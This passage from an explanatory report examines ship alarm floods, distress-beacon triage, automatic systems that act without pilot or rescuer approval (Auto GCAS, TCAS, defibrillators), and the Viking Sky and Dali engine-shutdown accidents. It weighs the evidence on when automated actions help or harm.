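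These add up to 223,525, almost exactly the number of times all ten alarms sounded in the six months examined (223,621). The "reduction" is therefore the number of past alarms that would not have sounded if every repair had been in place and worked perfectly. It is a reasonable estimate of what the repairs could achieve, not a count of the alarms that sounded afterwards.

Even a true before-and-after count from one ship could not exclude other causes, such as a new route, a different crew or calmer weather. Ship 2's records show how much alarm counts can change. The spa pool plant set off 97,215 alarms in 2023 but had dropped out of the top ten by the time of the pilot, which means it set off fewer than 8,336 in six months. A bioreactor for treating waste went from 133,809 alarms in a year to 8,336 in half a year. The engineers may have repaired these systems earlier, or the faults may have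 come and gone. A team that picks the ten worst alarms at a given time can therefore expect some of them to decline without its help. Repairing a random five of the ten first, and comparing them with the other five, would separate the effect of the repairs from declines that would have happened anyway.

Even without the percentage, few engineers would doubt the benefit of turning round a reversed valve, because the fault fully explains the alarm. Lloyd's Register also reports a 32 per cent reduction in the first week on a second cruise ship. It sells advice on alarm management and so has an interest in good results, so an independent count on several ships would be useful.

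The benefit to other ships of fixing their most frequent alarms would vary widely. The ten most frequent alarms made up 39 per cent of the total on an average ship, which is the source of the claim that fixing them could cut alarms by nearly 40 per cent. They made up 90 per cent on one ferry, but only 12 per cent on cruise ship 9, which had the worst alarm flood. Such repairs reduce alarms on ordinary days, but may do little about a flood in which thousands of different alarms sound after a single failure. Reducing a flood like that requires design changes, such as suppressing alarms from machinery that has already shut down.

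Engine control rooms have no equivalent of the bridge-alert standard. Norway raised the matter after the investigation into the *Viking Sky* blackout, and IMO began discussing a standard in January 2026. The Mission to Seafarers' *Lloyd's Register brings alarm management strategies to the IMO* reports that a group of member states and other organisations will continue the work.

### From a distress beacon to a rescue centre

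A ship's distress beacon starts transmitting when somebody switches it on or when it floats free of a sinking ship. Satellites in the international Cospas-Sarsat system pick up the signal and relay it to a ground station. The beacon's position comes either from a satellite-navigation receiver in the beacon or from calculations based on the signal. A control centre then forwards the alert to the rescue coordination centre responsible for that area.

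The signal includes a code that identifies the beacon. If the owner has registered it, staff at the rescue centre can look up the ship and a list of emergency contacts. They telephone the owner, call the ship by radio, look for it in tracking data and ask nearby vessels or harbours whether they can see it. Staff close many alerts at this stage because they find that someone has knocked the beacon during maintenance, tested it incorrectly or thrown it away with the battery still connected.

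Sometimes the calls make the alert more worrying, as when a relative confirms that the boat sailed that morning and is overdue. If nobody answers, staff learn little, because a crew in a liferaft cannot answer the ship's radio. Rescue centres therefore treat an unexplained alert as a real emergency. They can send a helicopter or lifeboat without confirmation when they have a position and their checks have not shown the alert to be false. An alert from an unregistered beacon with no position is much harder to act on, since staff have nobody to call and nowhere to search.

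Launching without confirmation can make sense. In an invented example, 3 in 100 alerts are real, and ignoring a real one is 200 times as bad as a needless launch. If a needless launch counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 6 units for ignoring an alert and 0.97 for launching. Launching is clearly better, even though the helicopter will usually find nothing.

Checking before launching can be better still. If ten minutes of telephone calls explain 80 per cent of false alerts, they prevent an average of 0.78 needless launches per alert. Checking first is then worse only if a ten-minute delay in a real emergency is more than about 26 times as bad as a needless launch. That could be true for someone in cold water without a liferaft. The centre can also avoid most of the delay by having the helicopter crew prepare while staff make the calls.

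### Why rescue staff can check and engineers often can't

Ships' engineers and rescue centre staff both face many false alarms because real danger is rare. A rescue centre keeps each alert open as a case until someone finds the beacon, contacts the crew or completes a search, and hands unresolved cases to the next shift. On a ship, however, an engineer can silence an alarm by pressing one button, and may leave no sign for the next watch that anything is unresolved.

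When nobody can tell whether the danger is real, rescue centre staff may launch a rescue because they are still uncertain. In the control room, a silenced alarm usually leads to nothing further unless the engineer decides to investigate or an automatic shutdown is triggered. Rescue staff also have someone to ask, whereas an engineer with a doubtful sensor may have to walk to the machine and look.

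Ships could copy parts of this arrangement, for example by requiring the outgoing engineer to hand over a list of every silenced alarm, but present alarm rates are too high for them to copy all of it. At 105 alarms an hour, an engineer has 34 seconds for each one. If a proper check took five minutes, the ship would need almost nine engineers doing nothing else. One engineer working without a break could check twelve an hour, which is close to the maximum that EEMUA 191 suggests.

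## Records of systems that act without human approval

Some dangers leave no time for a telephone call. Pilots and rescuers have long used machines that choose the response to these dangers and sometimes carry it out. The longest records come from fighter jets, airliners and defibrillators.

### A jet that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a US Air Force estimate that such crashes cause 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16 fighter but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses. The share of deaths is probably higher because pilots who know their engine has failed can eject, but pilots often don't realise they are about to hit the ground.

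The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position and motion to repeatedly calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* explains that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft out of danger and gives control back. The usual manoeuvre is to roll upright and pull up. This is an automated final decision, though Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

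The timing is the hardest part of the design. A jet 600 metres above flat ground, diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, loses 125 metres of height every second and needs about another 210 metres to level out in a hard pull-up (5 g). The pull-up therefore has to begin within about three seconds. A pilot attacking a target may intend to pull up after two seconds. If the system took over after one second, it would interrupt a pilot who was in full control. Waiting until almost three seconds makes such interruptions rare.

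Waiting until the last moment also removes most of the uncertainty about whether the danger is real. A pilot who still hasn't reacted with a fraction of a second left is very probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. A veto countdown would be useless here because, if there were time for one, the pilot could still pull up.

### Eleven aircraft and twelve pilots

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The higher count is undated and may no longer be current, since Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that Air Force technicians were still maintaining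 the system in March 2026.

Saves by Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, have no control group because nobody can repeat the same dive without it, but some are still convincing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system detected that a crash was imminent and rolled the aircraft upright. It is hard to see how the flight could have ended well otherwise. Because Auto GCAS acts so late, its saves are better evidence than most reports of averted disasters.

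However, a count of saves leaves out failures. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes into terrain. Even if it has never failed in service, 11 successes in 11 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 per cent. Comparing crash rates per flight hour for F-16s with and without the system would be a better test, if analysts allowed for differences in how the two groups fly.

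The flight tests were much larger, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. That record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 560 under the same conditions. But test crews set up these dives on purpose, and a pilot in combat may get into trouble in ways that nobody thought to test.

Survivors' accounts have a similar gap. Air Force Reserve Command describes a saved pilot's visit to the squadron that had tested the system. A pilot whose attack run the system had spoiled would be less likely to be invited, so these accounts are likely to underreport unwanted interventions.

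### How resistance gave way to trust

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides on US military experience, reports that Auto GCAS "met fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. Developers responded by interviewing and surveying pilots, repeatedly redesigning the system and being more open about how it worked.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations (pull-ups the pilot did not need), whether its manoeuvres resembled those a pilot would prefer, and whether training demonstrated its reliability. Norwegian ferry officers judged their automatic systems by a similar standard, good seamanship.

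As with an engine shutdown, a needless action can do far more harm than a needless warning. A false pull-up during low-level flight could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and a pilot who expected that might well switch the system off. Designers therefore accepted later pull-ups, which left less margin for error, to reduce the number of unwanted ones.

Unlike squadron pilots, who receive the finished product, test pilots help to develop the systems they judge. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute part of the system's success to how closely the engineers' and test pilots' cultures matched. In a later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, trust was related to the situation, to differences between pilots, and to what they had learned about the system. This fits the idea that experience builds trust, but to show it directly, researchers would have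 to question the same pilots before they first flew with the system and again afterwards, including those who had experienced an unwanted pull-up.

### Instructions that airline pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) selects a manoeuvre, but the pilot usually flies it. The system uses signals from nearby aircraft to estimate how soon they will come too close. It first warns the crew with a *traffic advisory*. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory* to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation, gives the example of an airliner that has to break off its landing and climb because another aircraft is performing aerobatics below. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

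According to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when an air traffic controller tells them something different. Aviation authorities gave TCAS this precedence because crews had reacted inconsistently, a problem the 2002 Überlingen collision exposed (Airbus, 2023). Pilots may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

When a pilot flies a TCAS manoeuvre by hand, the final decision is not automated, because the aircraft carries on towards the other one if the pilot does nothing.

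*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how pilots responded to TCAS advisories, using a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe that covered more than nine million flight hours. The study analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to react. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how pilots had responded to the main types of instruction after eight seconds.

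| Response | Climb or descend (270) | Level off (759) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

These figures come from the more lenient of two methods. The strict method is based only on whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. After eight seconds, pilots had followed 38 per cent of all advisories by the strict method and 55 per cent by the lenient one. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, adds that 34 per cent of responses were classed as opposite to the instruction under the strict method, compared with 1 per cent under the lenient one.

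Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS instructs the crew to descend at the same rate. Under the standard, the pilot has five seconds to react and should then change the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. A pilot who does exactly this will still be climbing at about 50 feet a minute after eight seconds, and the strict method could count that as flying the wrong way. The lenient method compares the response with what the pilot could have achieved in the time. It seems the better measure of how pilots behave, and IATA chose it for the safety data that it planned to share with airlines from 2025.

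Although pilots had a duty to obey the instructions to climb or descend, they correctly followed fewer than a third of them. Giving them more time made little difference. Crews who were flying level when the instruction came followed only 2 of 38 and made no clear response to 24.

### Why pilots might not follow TCAS

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study pilots' reasons, but many advisories concern aircraft that were never going to collide. Flight Safety Foundation reports that more than half of all resolution advisories in Europe came from two simple situations. In one, an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another cruises 1,000 feet above it. TCAS has no information that the first aircraft is about to level off, so it predicts a collision. A crew that knows about the planned level-off may see no reason to react.

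This could explain why pilots followed instructions to level off about twice as often as those to climb or descend, since they may have been about to level off anyway. It would also explain some of the slow responses, if pilots waited until they reached the altitude the controller had given them. But a crew that ignores an advisory is relying on the other crew to level off on time, and may be disrupting a manoeuvre that the two TCAS units have coordinated.

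Inexperience may also explain why some crews do not follow TCAS. The radar study recorded about one initial advisory for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might receive one every ten years. Pilots therefore have to get their practice in training. *TCAS RA Survey* found that about 5 per cent of pilots whose crews did not follow TCAS reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

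Following the instructions appears to keep aircraft further apart, but the evidence is thin. By the strict method, aircraft told to descend passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when crews followed the instruction (four cases), 295 feet when they didn't (twelve cases), and 60 feet when they went the opposite way (two cases). The researchers also counted only encounters that ended within 1,000 feet vertically, which excludes any where obeying produced a wider gap. For one type of level-off instruction, the order was reversed, and opposite responses ended with the widest separation. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this mostly to pilots who levelled off later than the method allowed. Researchers cannot properly measure the benefit from these records without knowing how close each pair would have come if nobody had reacted.

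TCAS gave some crews no instructions to follow. Over two weeks, it was not working on 1.4 per cent of airline flights, and another 0.6 per cent spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions to manoeuvre. Airlines are allowed to fly with broken TCAS for a limited time, and the researchers think most crews in the warning-only mode had selected it by mistake, so these flights are poor evidence that pilots reject the system.

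### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* explains that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds and that the aircraft then returns to its selected altitude. The crew monitors the manoeuvre and can take over at any time. If nobody responds, the aircraft now avoids the collision, so this is an automated final decision with an override.

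Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, in which crews left the autopilot on during 91 per cent of resolution advisories. This is better evidence of acceptance than a questionnaire, but leaving the autopilot on requires no action, so some crews may have done so because it was easier. The percentage may also be based on few advisories, about 145 if the flights averaged eight hours and had advisories as often as flights in the radar study.

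Airlines have been slower to adopt the function than their pilots have been to use it. Airbus reports that only slightly more than 30 per cent of its in-service A320-family and A330 aircraft had it activated, although many others already had the necessary equipment. Researchers could compare similar aircraft with and without the function to see whether automatic manoeuvres reach the required vertical speed more often. They cannot tell this from the 91 per cent figure.

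Another Airbus function reduces unnecessary advisories. When a traffic advisory sounds near the end of a climb or descent, the autopilot slows the aircraft's vertical speed, so TCAS no longer predicts a collision. Like the valve repairs on the cruise ship, this removes the cause of the alarm. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a European research document, proposes extending automatic manoeuvres to all aircraft with TCAS, because pilots' responses often differ from those TCAS is designed for.

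A system that manoeuvres automatically would also act on false advisories. On 1 March 2025, many crews near Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about aircraft that were not there. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that officials blamed tests of counter-drone equipment. Senator Ted Cruz said the equipment used a frequency similar to that of the aircraft's warning systems, according to Fortune (2025). Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing that day. However, a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats says the aviation regulator found that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside agreed requirements.

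Some crews took evasive action against these phantom aircraft, as the rules required, and an autopilot would have done the same. A pilot who could see an empty sky might have had reason to doubt that the aircraft existed. Letting pilots act on such doubts would be risky, though, because they can't reliably spot another aircraft by looking out of the window, and the other crew may be relying on them to comply.

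### The defibrillator's button

An automated external defibrillator reads the patient's heart rhythm through two adhesive pads. With semi-automatic models, like those in railway stations, the rescuer presses a button to deliver the shock. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button.

The user of a semi-automatic defibrillator can give or withhold a shock only when the device advises one. If it advises no shock, its decision is final. Most bystanders could not judge the heart rhythm, but they can see whether someone is touching the patient, which the device may not detect. The button lets them withhold the shock in that case.

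*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* found 132 errors when fire, airport rescue and ambulance crews in Boston used the devices. In two cases the patient received an inappropriate shock, and in the other 130 a patient who needed a shock did not get one. The operator was responsible for 70 of the missed shocks and the device for 55. The other five were unclassified.

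By a wide margin, most of the defibrillators' errors were misses. The study describes the devices as highly specific, meaning that they seldom advised an unnecessary shock, but only moderately good at detecting rhythms that needed one. Their high specificity makes it easier to let untrained people use them, although each miss may deprive a patient of their best chance of survival.

A fully automatic device would prevent only some of the 70 operator errors. It could not help if the user had attached the pads badly or moved the patient during the analysis. The counts also don't show how often users fail, since a service that treats more patients will make more errors. Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues tested 64 untrained volunteers on four defibrillator models in a simulated cardiac arrest. They measured whether the volunteers could apply the pads, where they put them, how long they took to deliver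 a shock and whether they touched the patient during it. Only the time to shock involves the decision to press the button.

The largest loss may occur before a defibrillator reaches the patient. In one audit of about 450 cardiac arrests, bystanders fetched a defibrillator before the ambulance arrived in only 36 cases. The device delivered a shock in nine of those cases and advised against one in another 20. Delivering the shock automatically, instead of waiting for someone to press a button, would not have helped the more than 400 patients who had no defibrillator beside them.

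Survival figures for patients whom bystanders shocked also lack a fair comparison. Someone who collapses in an airport is more likely than someone who collapses alone at home to have both a defibrillator nearby and a witness who starts chest compressions at once. The airport patient might have done better even without the shock.

### What the three systems share

Each system has a narrow task and is triggered by a condition that sensors can measure. The systems deal with dangers that leave little time to respond, and they activate so rarely that they take over little of anyone's ordinary work.

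| | Auto GCAS | TCAS flown by autopilot | Semi-automatic defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Flight path about to meet the ground | Predicted close approach | Heart rhythm that a shock can treat |
| Action | Rolls upright and pulls up | Climbs, descends or levels off | Charges and advises a shock |
| Person's power | Override | Take over by hand | Withhold the shock |
| Time available | Seconds | Under a minute | Minutes |
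| Afterwards | Pilot regains control in flight | Aircraft heads back to its selected altitude | Rescuer resumes compressions |

Rare activation alone is a weak reason to trust a machine, because most alarms about rare dangers can be false. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by activating only when almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose. The defibrillator avoids it because a person first finds someone who has collapsed. About a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital have a rhythm that a shock can treat. If a device detected 90 per cent of these and wrongly advised a shock for 1 per cent of the others, 97 per cent of its shock advice would be correct. The fire detector in the earlier example had a similar error rate, but only 9 per cent of its alarms were true.

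TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, has to act before it is clear whether the other aircraft will level off. Pilots can accept this more easily because a needless manoeuvre usually does little harm. The aircraft moves a few hundred feet and then returns. An automated action is easier to accept if it is almost certainly needed, or if it does little harm when it isn't.

These conditions may not be enough. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, which contributed to two fatal crashes, also had a narrow task and a measurable trigger. Systems that people rejected early seldom leave long records, so three systems that stayed in use cannot show which of their shared features made people accept them. The resistance to Auto GCAS suggests that even when a system meets all these conditions, the people who will use it need evidence that it works.

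### Emergencies that last for hours

Loss of oil pressure in a ship's engine meets most of the conditions, but shutting down the engine in a narrow channel may leave the crew with a second emergency, whereas Auto GCAS gives the pilot back an aircraft that is flying safely.

The automatic stop on the Norwegian ferries is a closer match. A ferry holding its position in calm water near the quay is usually safe, but stopping would be harder to justify in a storm or with another vessel close behind.

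A fire can threaten a ship for hours, but some of the decisions it requires, such as releasing water on a vehicle deck, are short and simple enough to automate with an override. The case for automating that step does not extend to the rest of the emergency, when the crew may have to decide whether more water would make the ship unstable, whether to turn so that smoke blows away from the lifeboats, or whether passengers are safer on board. Each choice reduces one danger and may increase another. No single measurement shows which danger is worse, and the answer can change as the fire spreads.

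Collision avoidance at sea most resembles TCAS, but ships cannot separate vertically as aircraft can. They share the surface with every other vessel, including small boats that have no equipment to coordinate with. In the European radar recordings, no TCAS advisory involved more than one threatening aircraft. At sea, several vessels may be close by, as in the busier scenario of the Belgian survey, and a turn away from one could take a ship towards another or into shallow water.

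TCAS also stops telling crews how to manoeuvre when they are near the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US accident investigation agency NTSB, reports that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but that its altitude limits prevented it from telling the crew how to avoid the helicopter. NTSB objected that proposed legislation would require only a study of whether lowering such limits was feasible.

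A similar system for ships would need limits near land, where turning to avoid a collision could run the ship aground. Traffic is often heaviest in harbours and narrow channels, so the system would have to leave the decision to the officer in many of the places where collisions are most likely.

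## What accident investigations show

Automatic shutdown systems, working as designed, have left large ships without propulsion in dangerous places at least twice in recent years. In 2019, protection systems stopped the engines of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in a storm off Norway. In 2024, a protection system stopped the engine of the container ship *Dali* as it approached a bridge in Baltimore.

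### Low oil on *Viking Sky*

*Viking Sky* has four diesel generators that power its propeller motors. One was out of service with a broken turbocharger when the ship left Tromsø on 21 March 2019. Two days later it crossed Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of coast, with 1,374 people on board.

Each generator's engine draws lubricating oil through a pipe from a shallow tank underneath. If the tank is low and the ship rolls, the oil runs to one side, the pipe can suck in air, and the oil pressure drops. Travel Weekly's *Viking Sky report says stricken ship nearly ran aground*, an account of the investigators' interim findings, gives the tanks' oil levels as 28 to 40 per cent of capacity. The engine manufacturer recommended 68 to 70 per cent.

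According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), no ship in the fleet had instructions on how full to keep these tanks. Engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine manufacturer about this in 2016, but it had no clear answer because the shipyard had designed the tanks. The company managing the ships knew about the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident.

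The tanks also had level sensors that could set off an alarm, but the crew had gradually stopped trusting them, with some reason. For one tank, the monitoring system used the wrong dimensions and showed 568 litres too little. Engineers "calibrated" the system by adjusting a setting until its readings matched their own measurements, and any of them could change the alarm limits without leaving a record.

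| Time on 23 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02–09:04 | Four low-level alarms sound for generator 4's oil tank, and nobody adds oil |
| 13:17 | The crew log a heavy-weather checklist, which includes the oil levels, as complete |
| 13:37 | Generator 4's oil pressure drops, then recovers within a minute |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down |
| 13:56 | Engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship loses propulsion and steering |
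| 14:12 | Engineers start pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 is running again |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors are working |

By 14:37 the ship was about one ship's length from running aground. At its average drifting speed of 4 knots, it would have covered that distance in less than two minutes. The first rescue helicopter did not arrive until 15:03, and the first tug came two hours later.

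### Eighteen alarms or four

The investigators' interim report, as quoted by gCaptain, listed 18 low-level and low-volume oil alarms between 5:00 and 9:04 that morning. Their final report describes four low-level alarms in that period. The interim figure may be higher because it includes low-volume alarms.

The crew had had several warnings before the ship started to cross Hustadvika, but an early official statement suggested otherwise. In *Viking Sky*, a press release from the days after the accident, the Norwegian Maritime Authority said that the oil was low but within set limits when the crossing began, and that the level alarms had not sounded by then. This could mean only that no alarm was active at that moment, since none sounded between 9:04 and 13:37, but most readers would conclude that the crew had had no warning.

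Too many alarms can't fully explain why nobody added oil. About 50 alarms sounded during the watch from 4 to 8 am, or 12 an hour, well below the benchmark of 30. The next watch had about 150, but 88 of those were tank warnings that came and went within two minutes at around 8:45, probably because of a brief fault in a sensor that the tank gauges shared. The last two oil alarms sounded about 19 minutes later, when the engineers had new reason to doubt the tank gauges. But the oil alarms at 5:02 and 7:04 came during the quieter watch, and the engineer acknowledged those without acting too. Distrust of the sensors is a better explanation, and the oil alarms were easier to distrust because each one cleared itself within a minute.

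During the morning, one of the engineers measured the oil in the tanks by hand and considered the levels normal. The measurement may well have been accurate, but the engineer had no instructions on the correct level and so nothing reliable to compare it with. Manual checks are a common remedy for untrustworthy alarms, but this one reassured the crew even though the alarm was right.

### Four seconds to react, or nearly nine hours

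The generators' protection system stopped an engine if its oil pressure stayed critically low for four seconds. The manufacturer included the delay so that the system would ignore short, harmless dips, not to give engineers time to cancel the shutdown. If there had been a cancel button, an engineer would have had to press it before knowing why the engine was stopping, because the alarm that gave low oil pressure as the cause reached the control-room screen about eight seconds after the shutdown alarm.

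Cancelling would also have been risky. The manufacturer told investigators that even a brief intake of air can cause a pressure drop that severely damages the engine. Generator 4 ran for eight minutes after its first pressure alarm, so a longer delay might have kept the engines running through a few more rolls, but it might also have ruined them. Generator 2 was running again 24 minutes after the blackout, which would have been impossible with wrecked bearings.

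The crew had far more time before the shutdown. The first oil alarm of the day came 8 hours and 43 minutes before the first engine stopped. When it stopped, the monitoring system showed 1.8 cubic metres of oil in generator 4's tank, which was 24 per cent full. The ship's transfer pump could move 10 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill that tank to 68 per cent in about 20 minutes.

After the first shutdown, the engineers took 27 minutes to diagnose the problem and start adding oil, and another ten to get generator 2 running. Their screen had shown the cause since 13:45, but among about 50 other alarms. The full blackout added roughly 1,000 more in ten seconds, and the system did not separate critical alarms from minor ones. To restart an engine, the engineers also had to reset the shutdown both beside the engine and in the control room, in the right order, and several attempts failed. They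 had practised recovering from a blackout, but never without a standby generator, so Bainbridge's warning about rarely used skills applied to them.

The ship's stabilisers also retracted automatically when the loss of two generators slowed it below 6 knots, which increased its largest rolls from about 6 degrees to 12. More rolling makes the oil pipes more likely to suck in air. However, the crew had extended the stabilisers again before the final shutdown, so it is unclear whether the retraction contributed to it.

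After the blackout, the crew successfully managed a different protection system. In the heavy seas, the propellers sometimes came out of the water and sped up, which could trigger an automatic stop of the motors. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood ready to reset them if they stopped. This worked because the crew knew which shutdown to expect and had someone in position before it happened.

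### What the regulator disputes

The investigators and the Norwegian Maritime Authority agree that the tanks held too little oil, but disagree about whether the tanks' design was legal. International rules require essential machinery to keep working while a ship rolls 22.5 degrees to either side and pitches 7.5 degrees. The shipyard, Lloyd's Register and the research institute SINTEF Ocean each simulated how the oil moved. All three found conditions within those limits in which the pipe would probably suck in air, so the investigators concluded that the design broke the rules.

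The regulator firmly believes that the design complies. It points out that the ships have had no drop in oil pressure since they began sailing with fuller tanks, and says it would have detained them if it had any doubts. This record is good evidence that more oil helps in the weather the ships have met, but weaker evidence that it would be enough in a 22.5-degree roll, since *Viking Sky* was rolling no more than about 6 degrees before the first shutdown. The rule is also vague, because it specifies the angles but not how quickly or for how long the ship rolls.

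They also disagree about the broken generator. The investigators say that the ship should not have left Tromsø without it, because passenger ships need spare capacity to get back to port after a fire or flood. The regulator replies that the fourth generator was low on oil too, so a blackout would probably have happened anyway. Both can be right, because sailing without the generator could have broken the rules without causing the accident. The investigators accept that all four generators might have failed.

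The disagreement about the tanks matters more for human oversight. In the regulator's view, a crew that keeps the tanks full has dealt with the danger. But if the investigators are right, a careful crew with full tanks may still lose its engines in some seas, and nobody has told crews how rough the sea can get before that happens.

### The *Dali* loses its cooling pump

Early on 26 March 2024, the *Dali* was leaving Baltimore at about 9 knots when a loose wire in a switchboard made a circuit breaker open, cutting off the ship's low-voltage electricity. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) puts the ship about 3,200 feet from the bridge at that moment, a little over three times its length.

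The low-voltage network powered the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling-water pumps. The high-voltage network was still working and kept the lubricating-oil pumps running. Eight seconds after the blackout began, the engine's control and safety systems detected the loss of cooling-water pressure and shut the engine down, as the shipbuilder had configured them to do.

Working in near darkness, the engineers restored low-voltage power in 58 seconds, which the NTSB considers timely. The rudder could move again, but it had little effect without the propeller pushing water past it. A second blackout followed about a minute later. The ship then hit the bridge, and the collapse killed six road workers.

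NTSB lists the shutdown as one of four safety concerns that did not cause the first blackout. It gives the probable cause as the loss of power from the loose wire, which led to the loss of propulsion and steering close to the bridge. The shutdown still turned a blackout of less than a minute into a lasting loss of propulsion. NTSB separately found that this configuration met the standards of its time but "endangered the vessel".

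### Six seconds on a dark bridge

Unlike the *Viking Sky* engineers, the *Dali*'s crew had a button for keeping the engine running, and six seconds after the shutdown alarm to press it. Pressing it would have kept the engine at its current speed of 32 revolutions a minute, about "slow ahead". The NTSB calls this an override, but it is a veto, because someone has to press the button before the engine stops.

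Only the station controlling the engine, which was the bridge, could cancel the shutdown. The engineers were best placed to judge whether the engine could manage without cooling water, but they had no working cancel button. The people on the bridge were dealing with a blackout and many alarms while steering the ship, and the NTSB considers it unrealistic to expect them to have used their button in time. The shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries (HHI), said it had intended the button for false alarms and sensor faults, but a crew would need at least as much time to distinguish those from a real loss of cooling.

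The engine had this shutdown because the ship's first owner asked for an engine that met the rules of the classification society Germanischer Lloyd, which required a shutdown for low cooling-water pressure. By the time of delivery, the owner had switched to ABS, whose rules didn't require the shutdown but allowed it if the crew could override it. HHI therefore kept the shutdown and added the option to cancel it. The engine's designer, Everllence, told the NTSB that it had not "specified or encouraged" the shutdown.

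If the engine had kept running, it might have overheated, but that danger was probably much less immediate than the danger of running without oil. Its cooling pumps restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returns, so it would have run slowly without them for about 103 seconds. It would still have had lubricating oil, and the designer evidently did not think that low cooling-water pressure always called for an immediate stop.

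The benefit of preventing the engine shutdown is also uncertain. The second blackout came about two minutes after the first and would have stopped the engine anyway. Since the rudder was working again after 58 seconds, the crew would have had both engine and rudder for only about a minute. The NTSB found that the shutdown made the ship less manoeuvrable, which does not mean that the *Dali* would otherwise have missed the bridge.

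The crew's settings had removed some helpful automation. In automatic mode, the ship's second transformer would have restored low-voltage power in about ten seconds, but the crew had the breakers in manual. The generators' normal fuel pumps would have restarted automatically, but the crew were using a maintenance pump that did not, and this caused the second blackout. According to The Waterways Journal, HHI replied that it had delivered the ship with redundant systems that restart automatically. With the automatic settings, the proper pumps and without the automatic cooling-water shutdown that protected the engine, the *Dali* would have been without steering for about ten seconds and would probably have kept its engine running.

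The NTSB recommended that Synergy, the *Dali*'s manager, identify every ship it operates with the same engine model and make sure that none of those engines shuts down automatically when cooling-water pressure is low. It asked HHI to alert the owners of other ships it had built with this engine and automatic shutdown. It also asked the US Coast Guard for a broader study of how large single-engine ships could keep propulsion and steering in restricted waters.

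### Protecting the engine and protecting the ship

| | *Viking Sky* | *Dali* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Low oil pressure | Low cooling-water pressure |
| Delay before shutdown | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Purpose of the delay | To ignore brief dips | To let the crew cancel |
| Likely harm from running on | Severe damage, possibly very soon | Overheating, with oil still flowing |
| Propulsion | Returned after 39 minutes | Did not return before the collision |

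Stopping an engine to prevent damage can also protect the ship. ClassNK, the *Dali*'s classification society, allows automatic shutdowns for faults that could lead to "complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion". An explosion endangers people directly. A complete breakdown would leave the ship without propulsion anyway, so stopping the engine first may lose only a few minutes of power and save an engine that the crew can restart. This is roughly what happened on *Viking Sky*, where the shutdowns endangered the ship but probably also preserved the engines that later moved it out of danger.

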